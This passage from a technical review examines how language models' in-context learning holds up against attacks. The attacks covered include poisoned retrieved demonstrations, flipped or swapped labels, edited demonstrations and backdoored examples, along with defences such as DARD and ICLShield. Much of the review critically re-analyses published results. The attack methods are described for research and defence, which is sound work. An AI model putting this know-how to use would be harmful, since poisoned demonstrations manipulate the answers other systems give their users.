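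They also conclude that DARD beats adversarial training by two points. The two methods have nearly the same accuracy under attack, at 30.68% and 30.53%. Adversarial training has the higher attack success rate only because its clean accuracy is three points higher. Adversarial training looks slightly better for someone who can retrain the model, but DARD comes close without retraining.

This is a better result than Zhuo and colleagues had when they put altered copies of demonstrations in the prompt and saw little benefit. The difference may be that DARD retrieves attacked examples to suit the query, though the models and tasks also differ. DARD has also had an easy test in one respect, because the attacks used to fill the store were the same three used to test it. (The description of the store contains an error, too. It mentions 7,293 distinct examples, but RTE's training set has only 2,489.)

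DARD was tested only against query attacks. It relies on the model paying close attention to retrieved examples, which also seems to have made retrieval more vulnerable to advICL, so DARD could plausibly make demonstration attacks more effective. ICLShield, by Ren et al., defends against demonstration attacks. Ren et al. describe a model given poisoned demonstrations as learning the real task and the attacker's pattern at the same time, with the stronger signal determining the answer. ICLShield adds clean demonstrations to strengthen the signal for the real task.

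### Retrieval in newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated Yu and colleagues' comparison on models from 2025 or 2026. Several recent studies test what happens when retrieved examples have wrong labels, but mostly without an attacker choosing them.

The most recent evidence comes from *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (Bodner, 2026), which tests classifiers that estimate how likely each answer on a fixed list is for a given text. Correctly labelled retrieved examples raised the accuracy of one such model, Jev, by 7.7 points. When Bodner relabelled 30% of the stored examples, giving each the label of a similar category, Jev's accuracy fell by 7.0 points. Six other decision models, including one built on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, lost 12.6 points on average, and four of them became less accurate than they were with no examples. Jev lost 3.9 points when the wrong labels were random, so plausible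 mistakes did more harm than random ones.

Wrong labels do even more damage when they all point to the same category. When Bodner changed the labels of correct examples in the prompt, Jev's accuracy fell 13.2 points more if the new labels all gave the same wrong answer than if they gave different ones. This may help explain why the attacker in Yu and colleagues' label-swap experiments did much better when free to make one label dominate. Each additional changed label also did more damage than the one before. On easy items with three correct examples, accuracy fell by 2.9 points with one label changed, 11.4 with two and 38.2 with all three.

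Labels in retrieved demonstrations can override a written definition. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B sort reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. They swapped the labels "assassination" and "terrorism" in the retrieved demonstrations but left the correct definitions in the prompt. The model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.806 to 0.430.

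They also found a likely reason for this dependence. On two of their three tasks, taking the most common label among the retrieved examples, without using a language model, gave 74% to 93% of the improvement that retrieval brought to Mistral-7B. If retrieval mostly supplies the labels of similar cases, anyone who can change those labels can greatly influence the answer.

Training may strengthen the habit of copying answers from the prompt. *Contrast Matters* (2026) fine-tuned four open models to translate and to turn questions into database queries, using prompts that contained examples. Models trained with similar, retrieved examples became more likely to copy, and less accurate when no close match was available. Models trained with random examples gained little from similar ones. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples during training avoided both problems. Yu and colleagues used LLaMA-2-7B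 without such training, so it may not copy in this way. But the result suggests that retrieval will affect robustness differently in different models, depending on how they learned to use their prompts.

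## Can correct demonstrations make answers worse?

Correct demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy, sometimes to well below its zero-shot score. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues edited the inputs of demonstrations but kept every answer correct. With 32 of these demonstrations, LLaMA-2-7B classified 56.9% of short, easy reviews correctly, compared with 96.4% with no demonstrations.

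### Correct and useful demonstrations

Let $g$ be the rule that gives the right answer to every input in a task. A demonstration $(x_i, y_i)$ is correct if $y_i = g(x_i)$, which anyone can check by looking at that demonstration alone. Its usefulness also depends on the rest of the prompt and on the queries. Let $\mathrm{err}(D)$ be the model's error rate on a given kind of query with the demonstrations $D$, and let $D \setminus i$ be the same set without demonstration $i$. The usefulness of demonstration $i$ is then

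$$U_i = \mathrm{err}(D \setminus i) - \mathrm{err}(D).$$

If the error rate is 14% without the demonstration and 10% with it, $U_i$ is 4 points and the demonstration is useful. If the rates are reversed, $U_i$ is −4 points and the model would do better without it.

Qiu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a film review:

| | Text | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstration | I can say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful. | positive |
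| Changed demonstration | I can't say, given my experience, that this film is wonderful. | negative |
| Query | I can say this is a beautiful place. | positive |

The negation reverses the meaning of the review, so the label changes too. A careful reader would agree with both labels, so this isn't label flipping. But a prompt full of such reviews fits two rules. The model could judge the whole sentence, or it could answer the opposite of what a word like "wonderful" suggests. Both rules give the right answer for every changed demonstration, but only the first does for the query.

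### What happened when the reviews changed

For sentiment, Qiu and colleagues used 32 demonstrations and averaged the results over 100 random draws. They repeated the instruction to answer "positive" or "negative" with every demonstration and query to make the task explicit. As a control, they replaced the reviews with neutral facts such as "The sun rises in the east." The table shows accuracy on unaltered queries.

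| Model | No demonstrations | 32 original | 32 changed | 32 neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

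(The paper's text describes the falls as starting from 96.4% for LLaMA-2-7B and 98.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but its detailed results show that these are the zero-shot scores.)

Replacing whole reviews with neutral facts changed the text much more than a negation did, yet it did far less harm. Simple confusion about the task therefore can't explain most of the damage, although it may explain some of it in LLaMA-2-7B, which lost 14 points even with the neutral facts.

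Keeping even a minority of the original reviews helped a lot. LLaMA-2-7B still scored 95.0% with half the demonstrations changed and 80.3% with three quarters changed. This fits the idea that two rules compete, since each original review is inconsistent with the rule of answering the opposite.

The test was very easy for the newest models, which scored 100% or close to it with no demonstrations. The large Gemma and Qwen models' scores may have held steady because these models didn't need the demonstrations. The test also probably had only 110 sentences, since every zero-shot score is a multiple of 1/110.

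Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on queries that contained the negation. Here the original demonstrations did the damage:

| Model, negated queries | No demonstrations | 32 original | 32 changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.6% | 48.0% | 88.7% |
| Gemma 4 2B | 52.7% | 46.1% | 28.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 58.2% | 39.2% | 15.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 84.5% | 46.1% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 91.8% | 96.7% | 99.8% |

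With unedited reviews as demonstrations, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy fell by almost half. A demonstration that helps with one kind of query can therefore hurt with another. Qwen 3.5 27B improved with both sets, which suggests that it was not ignoring its demonstrations in the first test.

### Logic and arithmetic

In the logic tests, Qiu and colleagues used eight demonstrations per prompt and averaged scores over five draws. They added irrelevant facts to the demonstrations and shuffled the premises, which left the demonstrations' answers unchanged. On the hardest problems, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 74.5% to 67.6%, still well above the 56.5% it scored without demonstrations. Some of the other drops could be chance. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.9% to 68.1% on medium problems, but its scores had a standard deviation of more than six points between draws.

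The arithmetic experiments used 16 demonstrations and ten draws, and added irrelevant numbers to the problems, such as the weight of marbles that the solver only has to count. On the more complex problems, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy dropped from 50.5% to 28.2%, while the 13B and 70B versions did not get worse.

### Position in the prompt

Changed reviews harmed LLaMA-2-7B more when they were near the query. With 28 of the 32 reviews changed, the model scored 58.1% when the changed ones came last, 70.1% when they came first and 72.9% when they were in random positions. Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern, scoring 92.8% when they came last and 85.2% when they came first. These results don't support a general rule that the examples nearest the query matter most.

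Even the effect in LLaMA-2-7B is hard to estimate. With 24 changed reviews in random positions, the model's accuracy was 88.2% in the position experiment but 80.3% in the main one, although the two conditions appear to be the same. With the changed reviews last, accuracy was 77.5%, so the effect of position is about 11 points or about 3, depending on which baseline is used.

### What the model may be inferring

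Qiu and colleagues think that a model uses its demonstrations to infer what kind of input to expect, as well as what the task is. They write the prediction as an average over hypotheses $h$ about the task and its inputs:

$$p_\theta(y \mid D, x) \approx \int p_\theta(y \mid x, h)\, q_\theta(h \mid D)\, dh,$$

where $q_\theta(h \mid D)$ is the weight that the model gives to a hypothesis after reading the demonstrations. Suppose there are just two hypotheses, and the changed reviews give a weight of 0.6 to "answer the opposite" and 0.4 to "judge the whole sentence". If "positive" has a probability of 0.1 under the first and 0.9 under the second, its overall probability is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.42, and the model wrongly answers "negative".

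Demonstrations may not all count equally. Let $w_i$ be the influence of demonstration $i$, with all the influences adding up to 1, and let $m$ be the total influence of the changed ones. If eight of 32 are changed and each counts three times as much as an original, $m$ is 24/48, or a half, rather than a quarter. For a changed demonstration, Qiu and colleagues derive

$$U_i \approx -\frac{w_i(1-m)}{1-w_i} \cdot \frac{d\,\mathrm{err}}{dm}.$$

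A changed demonstration is therefore harmful if the error rate rises with $m$. This is close to circular, since it means that changed demonstrations do harm when giving them more influence does harm. The formula also gives zero when $m = 1$, where all 32 reviews are changed. Removing one leaves 31 of the same kind, so no single review looks harmful, even though LLaMA-2-7B did worst in this condition. Measuring usefulness one demonstration at a time can therefore miss harm that the whole set does together.

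The experiments don't measure the influences $w_i$ directly, and Qiu and colleagues present their account as an abstraction, not a full description of the mechanism. The account also doesn't easily explain why Gemma 4 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B got worse on negated queries when the demonstrations contained negations too.

Another possible explanation is that the model copies the label of the most similar-looking demonstration. Such a model would also fail on "I can say" after reading many reviews that begin "I can't say". When Qiu and colleagues made the changed reviews look less like the originals, small numbers of them did less harm, as expected if the model were copying. Researchers could tell the explanations apart by using negated demonstrations that share almost no wording with the queries. If the harm remained, copying could not be the main cause.

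### Ordinary demonstrations can also do harm

A demonstration can lower accuracy even if nobody has edited it. In *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave small models three worked solutions that had reached the right answer. Compared with an instruction to work step by step, the solutions lowered Ministral 3 8B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 87.5% to 68.1%, but raised a small Gemma 4 model's accuracy from 67.7% to 77.9%.

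Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, found that adding more worked solutions could lower accuracy in mathematics, even for Llama 3.3 70B. But models with a reasoning mode benefited. For example, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on geometry rose from 66.2% with 16 solutions to 73.1% with 128. Solutions to questions that looked similar to the one being asked worked less well than solutions to dissimilar questions, probably because two problems can look alike but need different methods.

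### Order and choice

The order of a fixed set of demonstrations once had a large effect on accuracy. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tested four SST-2 reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some orders gave more than 85% accuracy and others about 50%, which is no better than guessing. An order that was good for one model could be bad for another, as with one that scored 88.7% with GPT2-XL and 51.6% with the next smaller GPT-2.

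Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, found a similar range, from 54.3% to 93.4%, for a small GPT-3 model and traced much of it to two biases. The model tended to give answers that were common in the prompt and answers that appeared near its end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time.

They corrected for these biases by replacing the query with "N/A" and dividing the model's scores for real queries by its scores for "N/A". In one prompt, "N/A" got 61.8% for "positive" and 38.2% for "negative". A review that scored 58% positive would get 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "negative", so the answer would change to "negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, but Lu and colleagues found that large differences between demonstration orders remained.

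Newer measurements show much smaller effects. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, most of them small and open, with ten sets of demonstrations in ten orders each. Accuracy varied with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points across orders of the same set and 2.3 points across different sets. For GPT-5 Nano, the figures were 2.3 for order and 2.0 for choice of set. Part of the difference from the 2021 results comes from the statistic, since a standard deviation is always smaller than the gap between best and worst. Still, ten orders with a standard deviation of two points would typically span only about six points.

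The order of demonstrations may matter more when they contain reasoning. Chung and colleagues found that order made little difference in classification, but in reasoning tasks it made a larger difference as they added demonstrations.

### Format

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and varied only formatting details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Answer". Across ten random formats, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points. The largest gap they report, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. They recommend publishing a range of scores across several formats instead of a single score.

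Some of this sensitivity may come from the scoring. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Gemma-2's accuracy on science questions had a standard deviation of 28 points across templates when scored by the probability of each answer option, but half a point when another language model judged its written answers. Human graders largely agreed with the judge. Sclar and colleagues also mainly used probabilities, so the gaps they found may be partly an artefact of the scoring, and attack experiments that score answers this way could have the same problem.

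Format still matters to some extent. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) compares layouts such as prose and tables on recent Claude and Gemini models and finds that none is consistently best. Claude Sonnet 5 did best with prose at one prompt length and with plain text at twice that length.

### A fair comparison for attacks

If reordering the demonstrations changes accuracy with a standard deviation of two points, the worst of 100 random orders will typically score about five points below average. Because reordering alone can cause that drop, a five-point drop found by an attack after a long search is little evidence of any other weakness.

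Bigger drops can be ambiguous too. The fixed-set version of advICL reduced LLaMA-7B to about 55% on SST-2, close to what a bad demonstration order alone did to the small GPT-3 model. The attacks that pushed accuracy towards zero are different, because a bad order usually makes a model favour one answer, which still leaves about half of a balanced test right.

An attack should therefore be compared with random changes of the same size, not just with the clean prompt. *Compared to What?* (2026) describes one way to do this. The experimenter measures what share of the text an edit changes, then has a language model paraphrase the original, changing a similar share but keeping the meaning. For the film review, the paraphrase might replace "can say" with "must say".

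The average result of such paraphrases is a fair baseline for an edit chosen in advance, like the negation. An attack that searches needs a stricter baseline, because even random edits look damaging if the experimenter keeps only the worst. With eight demonstrations, advICL tries about 400 edits per query, so its control should be the worst of 400 random edits of the same size. Suppose accuracy is 90% on the clean prompt, 86% after an average random edit, 75% after the worst of 400 and 60% under attack. Of the 30 points lost, four would be due to the average effect of an edit that size, 11 to picking the worst of 400, and 15 to the way the attack searches.

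## How much depends on the model's size and training?

Larger models often keep more of their accuracy when a minority of the demonstrations have wrong labels, but they also follow the labels more closely when most are wrong. Training can matter more than size. On one set of attacked film reviews, two models of similar size scored 30% and 59%.

### A limit on error that falls with size

In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang and colleagues analyse a one-layer transformer that solves regression problems, where every answer is a number. Each task has a hidden list of $d$ coefficients $\beta$, and the right answer to an input $x$ is $x^\top \beta$ plus some noise. The attacker can shift the population of tasks by up to a distance $\rho$, and the demonstrations come from the shifted tasks. With high probability, the worst-case error then satisfies

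$$\mathcal{L}_\rho \leq \mathcal{L}_0 + C_1\, \rho \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}} + C_2\, \frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt{k}} + O\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\right),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the error without a shift, $k$ is the number of demonstrations, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. The model's size enters through $m$, the head dimension. An attention head is the part of a transformer that decides which earlier text is relevant, and $m$ is the length of the lists of numbers that it compares.

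Zhang and colleagues conclude that the shift $\rho$ a model can withstand grows with $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the head dimension. If a head dimension of 64 is enough to withstand a shift of 1, it takes 256 to withstand a shift of 2. The number of extra demonstrations needed grows with $\rho^2$, so doubling the shift quadruples that number.

They checked the derivation with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so the limit does follow from the assumptions. But one assumption does most of the work. Zhang and colleagues start from the result that the best-trained version of this transformer performs ridge regression, a standard way to estimate coefficients from examples:

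$$\hat{\beta} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y.$$

Here $X$ and $y$ hold the demonstrations' inputs and answers, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the estimate is pulled towards zero. The formula doesn't contain $m$, so it implies that two well-trained models with different head dimensions would make the same predictions and an attack would hurt them equally. The factor $\sqrt{d/m}$ comes from a later assumption that wider heads make the predictions less sensitive to changes in the task. Because the theorem assumes this lower sensitivity, it doesn't explain why larger models would have it.

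### Flipping labels in 21 models

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 real models with between 0.1 and 7 billion weights. The main task was to label texts SAFE or UNSAFE. They flipped a share of the demonstrations' labels and recorded the largest share at which accuracy stayed above 70%, averaged over three runs. These are the results for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models:

| Model | Head dimension | Layers | Tolerated share, 4 demonstrations | Tolerated share, 8 demonstrations | Clean accuracy |
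|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 64 | 24 | 37% | 44% | 84% |
| 1.5B | 128 | 28 | 40% | 51% | 97% |
| 3B | 128 | 36 | 60% | 59% | 100% |
| 7B | 128 | 28 | 57% | 47% | 98% |

Tolerance rises from the 0.5B model to the 3B model and then falls. With eight demonstrations, the 7B model did barely better than the 0.5B model. Zhang and colleagues attribute the 3B model's lead to its extra layers. If so, the 1.5B and 7B models should be equally robust, because they have the same head dimension and number of layers, but the 7B model tolerated 17 points more than the 1.5B model with four demonstrations and 4 points less with eight.

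Size didn't reliably help in other families either. Cerebras-GPT tolerated 30% with 590 million weights and 20% with 1.3 billion, while Pythia tolerated 31% with 1.4 billion and 22% with 6.9 billion. (Zhang and colleagues also report that the three smaller Qwen models fit a power law almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.999, where 1 is a perfect fit. The values in the table for four demonstrations give about 0.77.)

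### What the tolerated share measures

The share of wrong labels a model tolerates depends on its clean accuracy as well as on how much damage the wrong labels do. Suppose two models each lose 3 points of accuracy for every 10% of labels flipped. The first starts at 97% and reaches the 70% threshold when 90% of the labels are wrong, while the second starts at 79% and reaches it at 30%. The second model looks a third as robust, although both lose accuracy at the same rate.

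A model with clean accuracy below 70% can hardly have a tolerated share above zero. Every BLOOM and OPT model in the test falls below that threshold, as do the smaller Pythia models. Across all 21 models, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between clean accuracy and the tolerated share, and concluded that a model must be able to learn in context before it can be robust. The threshold produces part of that correlation. Among the ten models in their cross-family table, all of which start above 70%, the correlation is about 0.77. The threshold also produces part of this lower figure, since a model that starts at 74% can lose only four points before reaching it.

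The highest scores have a different problem, because the model isn't getting its answers from the labels. When half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about the rule, and when 60% are wrong, they favour the opposite rule. A model that is still right more than 70% of the time at that point probably recognises the task from the words SAFE and UNSAFE and relies on what it learned in training.

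Zhang and colleagues found that even the 0.5B model tolerated 60% wrong labels on film reviews. With the same share of flipped labels, its accuracy fell 18 times as much on the safety task. They call the film-review result "pseudo-robustness" because the model could rely on prior knowledge, and they treat the safety task as the real test of in-context learning. But the 3B and 7B models' scores of 57% to 60% suggest that they relied on prior knowledge in the safety task too.

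The scores are also hard to reconcile with the described procedure. Zhang and colleagues say they flipped 0% to 50% of the labels, yet several scores are above 50%, and their appendix doesn't explain why. Three different conditions scored exactly 60%, so the test may have stopped there, in which case those models could tolerate more flipped labels than their scores show. But with four demonstrations, the share of flipped labels can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and no average of three of these is 60%. The program may have flipped each label with a set probability, or estimated values between the points it measured.

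Yu and colleagues searched for the most damaging labels to flip, but no one did so in these studies, so the shares of flipped labels that models tolerated are weak evidence of worst-case robustness.

### Larger models can learn the wrong rule

If larger models learn better from their demonstrations, they should also be better at learning false rules from them. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested this by flipping between 0% and 100% of the demonstration labels. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per answer, and the correct answers to the queries stayed the same. With all the labels flipped, a model that was 80% accurate would stay at 80% if it ignored the labels and fall to 20% if it learned the flipped rule perfectly.

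The average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with every label flipped. Small models' accuracy hardly changed and seldom fell below the level of guessing. Even the largest original GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about that level, so Lu and colleagues count it among the small models.

The size of text-davinci-002 isn't public, so it is weak evidence about the effect of size alone. Google's PaLM models are a cleaner comparison because the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights had the same training data. They showed the same trend, with accuracy as low as 31% when all the labels were wrong.

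Lu and colleagues also replaced "negative" and "positive" with "foo" and "bar", so that the models could learn the task only from the demonstrations. Small models lost far more accuracy than large ones. On RTE, the inference task, PaLM's accuracy was close to chance with 8 and 62 billion weights and well above it with 540 billion. Large models can learn the opposite rule from flipped labels, apparently because they can learn the right rule from meaningless ones.

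Newer small models still use the usual meanings of labels when demonstrations invert them. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights on eight classification tasks. With inverted demonstrations, the models followed the prompt more only by becoming less accurate, and none learned a coherent inverted rule. The "semantic override rate", meant to measure correct answers under the flipped meanings, was exactly zero. This measure must require more than a match with the flipped label, because every ordinary mistake on a task with two answers would match it.

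This makes it more likely that the Qwen models in Zhang and colleagues' test, which mostly fall within the same size range, were tolerant because of what the labels mean. Mishra and colleagues' test with "assassination" and "terrorism" suggests that Llama-3.3-70B, a newer and larger model, does follow swapped labels. GPT-4 is also more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 to backdoored demonstrations, which fits the same pattern.

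### How both results can hold

A larger model can withstand more wrong labels and still end up further from the truth when all of them are wrong. Suppose a model adds up two kinds of evidence. What it already knows contributes $a$, and its demonstrations contribute $b$ when every label is right. If a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, the total evidence for the right answer is

$$s(p) = a + b(1 - 2p).$$

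A positive total favours the right answer, and a negative total favours the wrong one. In a hypothetical example, a small model has $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.5$, a large one has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, and a model needs a total of 0.6 to stay above 70% accuracy.

| Labels flipped | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 100% | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The large model is more robust by Zhang and colleagues' measure, since it tolerates 60% wrong labels and the small one tolerates 40%. Lu and colleagues found that when every label is flipped, the small model performs at chance and the large one is reliably wrong. The two experiments cover different parts of the same curve of accuracy against the share of wrong labels.

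Whether size helps therefore depends on how many labels the attacker controls. If the attacker can change one demonstration in eight, most remain correct, and a model that learns well from them should recover the right rule. If the attacker supplies the whole set, a model that learns well is more vulnerable. Larger models also held up better against query attacks, both in Qiu and colleagues' test with negated reviews and under most of the attacks that Yu and colleagues transferred from smaller models, but both results have other possible explanations.

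No comparable test of flipped labels seems to exist for the leading models of 2026 at different sizes. These models already do most standard classification tasks well, which would raise $a$, and they are good at picking up patterns from a prompt, which would raise $b$. It's hard to predict which effect matters more.

### Label noise and unfamiliar tasks

*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same toy transformer as Zhang and colleagues but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It measures size by the rank $r$ of a matrix in the attention head, which is the number of independent directions in the input that the model can use. The head dimension limits this rank, so the two measures of size are closely related. The best model of rank $r$ uses only the $r$ directions in which inputs vary most.

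Shi and colleagues then add random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ to the demonstrations' answers. For a model trained on long prompts, the error is roughly

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \|\xi\|^2 + \frac{1}{k}\Big[(r+1)\|s\|^2 + r\|\xi\|^2 + r\sigma^2\Big],$$

where $s$ is the part of the task that lies in the directions the model uses and $\xi$ is the part in the directions it ignores. (Both sizes are weighted by how much the inputs vary in each direction.) A larger model ignores less, so the first term shrinks. The noise term $r\sigma^2/k$ grows, because every extra direction is another way to fit the noise.

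If the small model already uses every direction that matters, extra size only does harm. Raising the rank from $r$ to $r'$ then adds about

$$\frac{r' - r}{k}\big(\|s\|^2 + \sigma^2\big)$$

to the error. With 16 demonstrations, $\|s\|^2 = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$, going from 4 directions to 12 adds 1. If the noise variance is 3, it adds 2. Shi and colleagues prove a similar result for a two-layer transformer that classifies inputs by combinations of features. By their formula, a model that covers 64 features takes in about 2.3 times as much noise as one that covers 4.

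The formula also helps explain why the two theories disagree. In Zhang and colleagues' theory, the attacker changes the task. If the new task depends on directions that a small model ignores, $\|\xi\|^2$ is large and a bigger model does better. In Shi and colleagues' theory, the task stays the same but the labels become unreliable, so a bigger model can do worse. Real flipped labels are closer to the second case, but the noise in that theory is random, whereas an attacker could choose errors that all point the same way.

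Shi and colleagues also repeated the flipped-label experiment on Llama models with up to 70 billion parameters, using 16 demonstrations. Larger models were more accurate with correct labels and lost more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rose, while the small models' accuracy stayed flat. The researchers describe the small models as more robust to noise, but these models may have made little use of the labels.

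In another test, the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to a demonstration and measured how strongly the models linked each sentence to the label. Llama 2 13B focused mainly on the relevant sentence, while the 70B model focused on both. This fits the idea that larger models take in more of the prompt, whether or not it is useful, but the test compared only two models.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

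Instruction tuning trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM. When every label was flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model did worse than guessing. The tuned models learned better from meaningless labels, and the 8-billion-parameter version beat its base model by 9.6 points. Tuning seems to have improved the models' ability to learn from labels but strengthened their reliance on the labels' usual meanings even more.

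The same training probably doesn't give every model this protection. OpenAI also tuned text-davinci-002 to follow instructions, but the model's accuracy still fell to 22.5%. Lu and colleagues couldn't compare it with an untuned version, because they didn't know what else differed between OpenAI's models.

Zhang and colleagues report almost no difference between base and instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that could do the task. These are the results with four demonstrations:

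| Model | Tolerated share, base | Tolerated share, tuned | Clean accuracy, base | Clean accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0% | 37% | 57% | 84% |
| 1.5B | 53% | 40% | 100% | 97% |
| 3B | 60% | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The base and instruction-tuned models match only at 3B, where both may have reached the test's maximum. At 1.5B the base model tolerated 13 points more than the instruction-tuned model, the opposite of what the PaLM comparison suggests. At 0.5B the whole difference could come from clean accuracy, since the base model's was already below the threshold. Three sizes with three runs each are too few to tell whether instruction tuning helps.

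### In-context learning and fine-tuning under natural shift

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) compared prompting and fine-tuning, two ways to use a model for a new task, across more than 350 models and 16 question-answering datasets. The reference dataset was SQuAD, which contains questions about Wikipedia articles. The other 15 included questions about news stories, Amazon reviews, film plots and medical articles.

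A model that scores higher on SQuAD usually scores higher elsewhere too, so comparing scores on the other datasets would mostly reward general ability. Awadalla and colleagues instead used effective robustness. Picture a graph with each model's SQuAD score along the bottom and its average score on the other datasets up the side. The fine-tuned models form a rising line that lies below the diagonal, because nearly all of them do worse away from SQuAD. A model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

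$$E(f) = A_{\text{other}}(f) - T\big(A_{\text{SQuAD}}(f)\big),$$

where $A$ is a model's score and $T$ gives the score that the line predicts. If fine-tuned models with 80 on SQuAD average 55 elsewhere, a prompted model with 80 and 62 has an effective robustness of 7 points. (The numbers are invented.)

Models that used in-context learning and zero-shot models were both well above the line, so the advantage doesn't require demonstrations. It may come from leaving the weights unchanged, since fine-tuning can make a model too specialised to its training set. Consistent with this, GPT models lost effective robustness as Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of fine-tuning examples from 16 to 1,024. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, gave no noticeable benefit.

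The result is less favourable to prompting in absolute terms, because the best fine-tuned model scored about the same as the best model using in-context learning on the other datasets and more than ten points higher on SQuAD. Fine-tuning on SQuAD also gives a model an advantage there that a zero-shot model lacks, so some drop on other datasets is expected. SearchQA was an exception to the general pattern, since the only prompted models with extra robustness on it were GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT.

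Awadalla and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of weights and effective robustness in fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 models.

But these are all natural shifts, and none of them tests resistance to attack.

### Prompt-based training under attack

Nookala, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Prompt-based Few-Shot Learning for Natural Language Understanding*, tested whether the advantage holds under attack, using ALBERT, a model with 235 million weights, on six tasks from Adversarial GLUE. "Few-shot" here means 64 training examples for each answer. All the methods update the weights, so none is in-context learning as the term is used elsewhere.

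LM-BFF comes closest to in-context learning. It phrases the task as a sentence with a blank, puts demonstrations next to the input, and fine-tunes the model to fill the blank. PET trains on several wordings of the prompt and combines the predictions. iPET also uses unlabelled texts, which the model labels itself.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on all the data | 91.7% | 59.3% | 35.3% |
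| Ordinary few-shot fine-tuning | 66.2% | 50.9% | 23.1% |
| LM-BFF | 81.4% | 51.3% | 36.9% |
| PET | 78.6% | 57.2% | 27.2% |
| iPET | 80.8% | 58.1% | 28.1% |

Nookala and colleagues judge robustness by the relative loss and conclude that prompting's advantage under natural shift doesn't extend to attacks. The relative loss has the same weakness as the attack success rate. It ranks ordinary few-shot fine-tuning as the most robust method, even though that method answers the fewest attacked queries correctly. Still, the results for LM-BFF support their caution. With the same number of labelled examples, LM-BFF was 15 points more accurate than ordinary few-shot fine-tuning on clean inputs but less than half a point more accurate on attacked ones.

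Nookala and colleagues also varied the size of ALBERT. On film reviews, the smallest version, with 12 million weights, fell from 85.6% to 34.2% accuracy under attack, losing 60% of its accuracy. The largest fell from 94.0% to 54.1%, losing 42%. They report the same trend on MNLI, but their figures don't show it. The largest model was more accurate than the smallest both without an attack (76.7% vs. 52.5%) and under one (47.1% vs. 32.9%), but it lost a similar share of its accuracy (39% vs. 37%).

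The kind of training made a bigger difference than model size. Nookala and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large (334 million weights) and RoBERTa-large (355 million) in the same way. BERT scored 89.8% on clean film reviews and RoBERTa 93.5%, but on attacked reviews they scored 29.9% and 58.8%. The two models differ mainly in their original training, which is the most likely cause of the gap. However, the attacked reviews were ready-made, so some of the gap may arise because the edits happened to work better against BERT.

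### Why the form of fine-tuning matters

*Model-tuning Via Prompts Makes NLP Models Adversarially Robust* (Raman, Maini and colleagues, 2023) reports a more favourable result for prompts. It compares two ways of fine-tuning all of a model's weights on the full training data. The standard method adds new layers, which start with random weights, to turn the model's hidden state into an answer. Tuning via prompts instead adds a phrase with a blank to the input, and the model fills the blank with a word, as it did in its original training.

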